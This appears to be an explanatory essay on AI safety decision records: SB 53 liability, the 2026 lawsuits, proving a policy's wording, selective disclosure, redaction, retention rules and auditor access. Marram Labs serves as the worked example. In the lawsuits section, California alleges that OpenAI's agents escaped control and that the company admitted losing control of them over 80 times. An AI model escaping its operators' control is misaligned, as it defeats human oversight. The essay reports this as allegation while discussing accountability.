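California's Senate Bill 53 makes the date and wording of safety statements legally important. It prohibits developers of the models trained with the most computing power from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own safety framework. The civil penalty applies only to large developers, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it.

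The law excuses a statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. Both conditions have to hold, so an honest but careless statement can still break the law.

Suppose Marram Labs is a large developer and wrongly stated in its system card on 17 March that Marram 2 was below the biology threshold. RD-15 is good evidence of good faith, because it shows that managers had a score of 54% in front of them. It is weaker evidence of reasonableness, because it also shows the evaluator Mina Sato's objection and the waiver for the outside testers' final report. Marram Labs could answer that its framework used the measured score and that it had answered her objection before release. It would have much more trouble defending the statement if it left the system card uncorrected after the report arrived on 25 March.

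A company might decide to keep fewer records, but it would then have little evidence that it believed its own statement. If a company's reading of its framework is disputed, as OpenAI's was over GPT-5.3-Codex, a dated internal ruling would help show that the company held that reading in good faith, but not that the reading was reasonable.

SB 53 doesn't cover every safety claim. It defines catastrophic risk as certain kinds of incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A false claim that a chatbot is safe for children would normally fall under consumer law instead.

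### Past statements in the 2026 lawsuits

Several lawsuits from October and November 2026 rely on what AI companies had said about safety. No trial has tested the lawsuits' allegations.

On 14 October, eight states filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI with largely shared text. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety. For example, the states say OpenAI did not fulfil a pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. A web capture could prove that OpenAI made the pledge, but proving that the company broke it would require records of how it used its computers, which outsiders don't have.

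Texas sued nine days later under its deceptive trade practices law. Smalley (2026), in *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*, reports that the state wants up to $10,000 per violation and seeks to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

California's suit, filed on 16 November, is the most relevant to safety records. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. The state also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and, in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The caption cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53.

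California makes its factual allegations "based on information and belief", meaning that it believes them but does not claim first-hand knowledge. In a separate suit against OpenAI, the Florida Attorney General pleaded the defendants' public statements on personal knowledge and everything else on information and belief. Anyone can save a public statement, but a state usually needs the company's records to show that it was false. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. It also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

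Four nonprofits use past statements in the opposite way, arguing that five AI companies' warnings are true and that a court should therefore stop the companies. Their complaint, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed on 12 November, quotes the estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a roughly 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

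The nonprofits want the court to believe these warnings, so the hearsay rule applies. They can generally use Anthropic's statements against Anthropic, but the rule that allows this does not let them use the same statements against Google or Meta. Even admissible statements may be weak proof, since Amodei's figure is a personal estimate and companies write warnings to investors partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

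The nonprofits and Texas both quote a remark by Altman that AI will probably lead to the end of the world. The nonprofits, citing a 2024 web article, quote him as adding that "there will be great companies created". Smalley's report of the Texas complaint has "there'll be great companies". This difference is harmless, but a similar slip in a quoted threshold could decide a case, so a lawyer should find the original recording.

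### Proving what a policy said on release day

Marram Labs raised its virology threshold from 60% to 65% internally on 1 June 2026. On 10 June it released a model that had scored 62%, and on 30 June it published the new framework. California wants to prove that the published framework said 60% on the day the model was released. Suppose the model came out at 10:00 UTC and the following evidence exists.

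| Item | What it shows | How to get it admitted | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marram Labs' formal admission that its website said 60% that day | The published wording | Request for admission | Nothing on this point |
| Tracker's copy from 12:00 UTC on 10 June, with a hash and a trusted timestamp | The wording two hours after release | Testimony or a 902(13) certificate from the person who runs the software | Whether other visitors saw the same page |
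| Wayback Machine captures from 8 and 24 June | The same wording before and after release | The Archive's affidavit | Whether the page changed and changed back in between |
| Marram Labs' own log of website edits | No edit to the framework from 1 to 29 June | As the company's own statement, with evidence that the log is genuine | Whether the log is complete |
| Ortiz's capture from 4 July | The later wording, 65% | Her testimony | What the page said on 10 June |

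The formal admission is the best and cheapest item. Without it, California should use the tracker's copy with the two captures, because they come from separate organisations and cover each other's gaps. Ortiz's capture is the most carefully documented item in the table, but it has the wrong date.

Marram Labs may agree that the website said 60% but argue that the rule in force was already 65%. To support this, it would offer its internal policy entry from 1 June, with a trusted timestamp from that day and a 902(11) certificate to get it admitted as a business record. California could reply that the company had told the public only 60%. The court would then have to decide which version bound the company, a legal question it could not settle with captures or timestamps.

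The state has to prove the 62% score separately. It could use the company's test record, with the saved answers to check the grading. If it has only a system card that reports 62%, it can prove what Marram Labs said about the test, and that statement is evidence against the company. But an expert would still need the answers to check whether 62% was right.

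## Opening confidential records to auditors and regulators

A court can order a company to hand over its decision records, but usually only after someone has suffered harm and sued. Auditors and regulators can read the same records earlier, without the company having to publish them.

### Why most of the record stays private

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to the company's safety work. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. A decision log contains a lot of both kinds of information. For example, a safeguard sign-off may list the attacks that still get past a model's protections, and the saved answers from a virology test may help somebody grow a virus. The log also holds personal data, including the names of junior staff who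 objected to a release.

These reasons justify hiding particular fields, but seldom a whole entry. The date of a decision, the version of the policy and the existence of a waiver rarely help a competitor or an attacker. But they can embarrass the company, which gives it a motive to call them trade secrets.

### Showing one entry without the rest

**Selective disclosure** means showing a reader part of a record with proof that the part belongs to the whole. The company first publishes only the log's signed state. Later it shows an auditor chosen entries, each with an inclusion proof.

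On 13 March 2026, Marram Labs, the invented developer, signed the state of its log, which then held 1,204 entries. In June an auditor asks for RD-15, the decision to release Marram 2. The company gives her the entry and a proof of at most 11 hashes. If the entry and the proof produce the root hash published in March, she is reading the entry as it stood on 13 March. She learns nothing about the other 1,203 entries.

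The company can also hide part of an entry if the software hashes each field separately, together with its own long random number, and then calculates the entry's hash from the field hashes. To show the threshold but not the evaluator's name, the company reveals the threshold and its random number and supplies only the hash of the name. Some digital driving licences use the same method to let people prove their age without showing their address. A developer has to build this in from the start, because if it hashes an entry as a single block, it can later show only the whole entry or none of it.

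The auditor should choose which entries to read, because a company that chooses can pick the flattering ones. The signed state includes the number of entries, so if she asks for entry 611, the company can't claim it doesn't exist. The company should also show her the type and time fields of every entry, so she can find every waiver, for example, and ask to read them all.

### What a redacted entry must still reveal

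A reader who sees a blank space can't tell whether it hides a phone number or a waiver. Every redaction should therefore leave a label with the kind of information removed and the reason. Here is how Marram Labs could publish RD-15 in April:

| Field | Public version | Reason for redaction |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type | RD-15, release decision | |
| Decided and entered | 13 March 2026, 15:10 and 15:22 UTC | |
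| Policy and threshold | Version 2.3, section 4.2: 60% on the virology test | |
| Result | 54%; corrected to 60.5% by CR-4 | |
| Questions and saved answers | Withheld: 200 questions | Dangerous detail |
| Approved by | Karin Holt, chief safety officer | |
| Objection | One, by an evaluator, before release; overridden. Name withheld | Personal data |
| Waiver | WV-7: release before the outside testers' final report | |
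| Outside testers' interim report | Withheld: 14 pages | Testers' trade secrets |
| Redacted by | Ada Lunn, 2 April 2026; hash of each withheld item attached | |

The company may hide who objected, but not that somebody did. The same rule applies to waivers, corrections and discarded runs. A regulator who later obtains the full entry can use the hashes to confirm that the hidden parts haven't changed.

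Evaluators don't always label what they leave out. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledges that the report leaves out some interesting supporting details without a note. Omitting these notes keeps a report readable, but a short list of redactions at the end would too, and it would let readers judge their relevance for themselves.

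### What companies must keep, and for how long

California's Senate Bill 53 lets developers redact the documents they must publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Developers must describe and justify each redaction in the published version, as far as those concerns allow. They must keep the unredacted information for five years.

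This duty covers safety frameworks and the reports that accompany new models, but not an internal entry like RD-15, which the company never had to publish. But large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law exempts those summaries from public-records requests.

The EU's code of practice comes closer to requiring a decision log. Under Measure 10.1, signatories keep detailed descriptions of a model's architecture, its evaluations and their results, and its safety mitigations, and give them to the European AI Office on request. They retain this documentation for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. They must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment and mitigation, but they needn't hold the information about those decisions in one place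 and may compile it when the AI Office asks. This saves work, but it means staff assemble the file after they know who will read it. A company with an anchored log could send the original entries instead.

As first passed, New York's RAISE Act would have required developers to keep unredacted safety protocols and detailed test records for as long as they deployed a model, plus five years. The amended act appears to require them to keep redacted information for only five years, as California does. A developer that operates in all three places should keep everything for ten years after a model's last release, and longer if a lawsuit is likely.

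### How much an auditor gets to see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies' safety and security practices, defines four AI Assurance Levels according to how much confidence an audit can justify. At the first and lowest level, auditors examine one system for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they see more non-public information and examine the company as a whole. The highest level involves continuous checking that should remain reliable even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. The proposal recommends the first level as a baseline and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

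A label stating the level of an audit would stop a company from using "audited" for both a week of testing and a year of inspection. An auditor of a decision log should state which level she reached, because finding no missing entries means little if she saw only the entries the company selected.

How much an auditor can establish depends on her access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three access levels, each combining access to the model, information about it, and time. At AL1, evaluators can only question the model and get minimal information. At AL2, they see some of its internal workings and get substantial information. At AL3, they get comprehensive information and full access to the model's internals, including the ability to fine-tune it. The paper suggests AL1 for minor updates and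 AL3 where, for example, a release depends on the results.

Current practice can be far from AL3. Two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The levels concern tests of models, so they don't specify who may read minutes, waivers or computing bills. An auditor with full access to a model's weights could still be unable to find out who approved its release. The auditor's agreement with the company should therefore name the record systems the auditor may read.

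More access also creates more places from which secrets can leak. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) describes two incidents. In March, attackers stole a key for using public AI models and ran up charges. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but calls both near-misses. METR (2026) had explained in February that it sorts information into six confidentiality levels and that staff refer to the most sensitive unreleased models by code name.

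Charnock and colleagues point to safeguards from other industries, such as temporary accounts, rooms where auditors read documents on site, and logs of which files they opened. An auditor who can't take documents away can't prove later what she read, so she should leave with the log's latest signed state and a hash of every document. Documents whose text someone could guess should have a random number added before hashing.

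### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, which would publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment, office space and tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions within predefined categories and decides what falls within them. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) says the categories include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

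In two assessments published on 5 November, METR describes broader redaction terms. For both, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether its own findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows how much a reader can learn under these terms. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR says the review describes every redaction that mattered to these conclusions.

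The other report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), fared worse. It examines how far AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know which evidence is missing, but they have to take METR's word for what it showed.

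The House of Commons committee on business and science also failed to obtain the full report. Its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic about the report on 27 November. In reply, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused to provide the unredacted report or the omitted information, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Anthropic's reason may be good, since a faster race between developers could be dangerous. Even so, METR and Anthropic could publish a timestamped hash of the full report, so that any committee or regulator that later obtains a copy can check it.

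OpenAI's arrangement with the nonprofit research lab Transluce sends the complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which sits above management. Published findings are more limited. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will also report what access it requested and what OpenAI declined. The committee isn't an outside body, but it can question executives who might want findings left out.

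Refused requests can matter as much as redactions. Apollo Research is running a separate four-month pilot at OpenAI. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement. Apollo soon used that right when its head of research said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). An auditor without this right might have had to publish a reassuring report without being able to say how little of the company's work it covered.

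### Finding decisions that nobody recorded

An auditor who starts from the log can check only what is in it, so to find omissions she has to start from another source. Financial auditors routinely do this to find debts that a company left out of its accounts. They look at the payments the company made after the end of the year and check whether any of the bills belonged in that year's accounts.

An audit has to start from a source that the people being audited don't control. For several years, auditors of the German payments company Wirecard reportedly relied on documents from the company and a trustee to confirm large balances at a bank in Singapore, without asking the bank directly. In 2020 Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion probably didn't exist.

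An AI company's decisions leave traces in many places:

| Source | Event it can reveal | Entry to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Bill, direct from the cloud provider | Hours on the evaluators' machines | Test run, including discarded runs |
| Public website and customer notices | New model, wider access, withdrawal | Release decision |
| Access-control system | Staff or agents gain use of an unreleased model | Internal-use decision |
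| Calendars | Meeting of the release review group | Decision, or a note that the group made none |
| Invoices from outside testers | A report arrived | Link from a finding or a correction |
| Private staff interviews | Spoken waiver or ignored objection | Waiver or objection |

The audit could then run as follows.

1. Save the log's latest witnessed state, so that the company can't add missing entries once it knows what the auditor is looking for.
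2. Write down which events need an entry, using the company's own rules, and how late an entry may be.
3. Collect the events from the outside sources, remove duplicates, and fix the list.
4. Check every event in the most serious categories, such as releases and threshold findings. Draw a random sample of the rest.
5. Look for a matching entry in the saved state. Count late entries separately.
6. Ask about each gap, and test the answer against another source.
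7. Report the size of the list, the sample, the gaps, the explanations, and any source the company refused to provide.

Suppose 2% of the listed events lack an entry. Each randomly chosen event then has a 98% chance of being properly recorded, and the chance that a sample of 150 contains at least one gap is

1 − 0.98<sup>150</sup> ≈ 0.95

An auditor who checks 150 events and finds no gap can be about 95% confident that fewer than 2% of the listed events are missing from the log. If 0.5% were missing, she would find a gap in a sample of that size only about 53% of the time, and she would need to check roughly 600 events to raise that chance to 95%. If she finds three gaps in 150 events, her best estimate of the missing share is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 0.4% and 6%.

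Random sampling is a good way to find sloppy record-keeping, but it will probably miss a single buried decision. If the list has 2,400 events and the company has hidden one waiver, a sample of 150 has a 6% chance of including it, so the auditor should check every serious event. Neither method covers events that never reached her list. A waiver that two managers agreed on in a corridor may leave no record, so she should interview people who had to act on decisions as well as those who made them.

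A gap in the records is a reason to ask what happened, and many gaps have ordinary explanations. At Marram Labs, the cloud provider's bill might show six hours of use on the evaluators' machines on 4 March, although the first recorded virology run, TR-118, took place on 5 March. Someone may have been installing software. But if the machines' files show that 200 virology questions were sent to Marram 2 that day, there was an earlier run, and the auditor will want to know its score.

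### Objections from developers and their staff

People may write less candidly if they expect an auditor to read their words. Some evidence comes from the US Federal Reserve, where members of the interest-rate committee learned in 1993 that the Fed had kept transcripts of their meetings. The Fed then agreed to publish the transcripts after five years. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that members became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat also found more conformity, but they found better preparation too, and that effect seemed stronger.

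Confidential auditing probably does some damage, but it should do less than publication. A developer can limit the damage by recording decisions, reasons and objections but not every remark in the discussion. It can also make sure that whoever reads the records can't punish the people who wrote them. American pilots report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilots report them promptly. An evaluator like Mina Sato may need similar protection to state her objection honestly.

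Lawyers rightly worry that clear records can hurt a company in lawsuits. To reduce that risk, a company might route safety findings through lawyers so that legal privilege keeps them secret. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods studied this practice in data breach investigations and found that lawyers often discouraged investigators from writing down their findings and recommendations, which made it harder for companies to learn from the breach.

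Under US banking law, a bank that gives privileged documents to its federal supervisor keeps the privilege against everyone else. AI developers have no equivalent protection when they show documents to an auditor they chose, so legislators who want candid audits should consider creating one. Until such a law exists, a developer can keep legal advice in separate files and leave test results and release decisions in the ordinary log.

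A more practical complaint is the staff time required, especially if evaluators have to do the paperwork. Five log entries a day at ten minutes each take 50 minutes. The omission test takes longer, since 150 events at 20 minutes each take 50 hours. Charnock and colleagues also mention the work of setting up secure access, and suggest appointing one person to deal with the evaluators. That person should not be an evaluator.

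Audits can still become very expensive if auditors insist on checking everything. After the Enron scandal, US law required auditors to examine public companies' financial controls, and the early audits were notoriously exhaustive. In 2007 regulators told auditors to concentrate on the controls most likely to matter. In a survey by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the average annual cost of compliance then fell from about $2.9 million to $2.3 million. AI developers could avoid some of this expense by agreeing on which categories are serious before the first audit.

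The hardest objection to answer is that a tidy file can take the place of judgement. An auditor could tick every field of RD-15 without asking whether 200 virology questions are a sensible way to measure danger. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature given the state of the science. Companies don't make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring that risk. She argues that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement.

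One of METR's earlier reviews is a useful model. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. With access to non-public material, METR found that a summary of a staff survey had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also criticised the survey's size, framing and questions. METR agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, but thought Anthropic's report didn't establish this.

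Checking the log would have caught only the miscounted answer. Auditors of safety decisions should therefore give two separate opinions, one on whether the record is complete and unaltered and another on whether the evidence in it supports the decision. The second opinion requires reviewers who know the subject and are free to disagree with the company, and it will often be less certain than the first.
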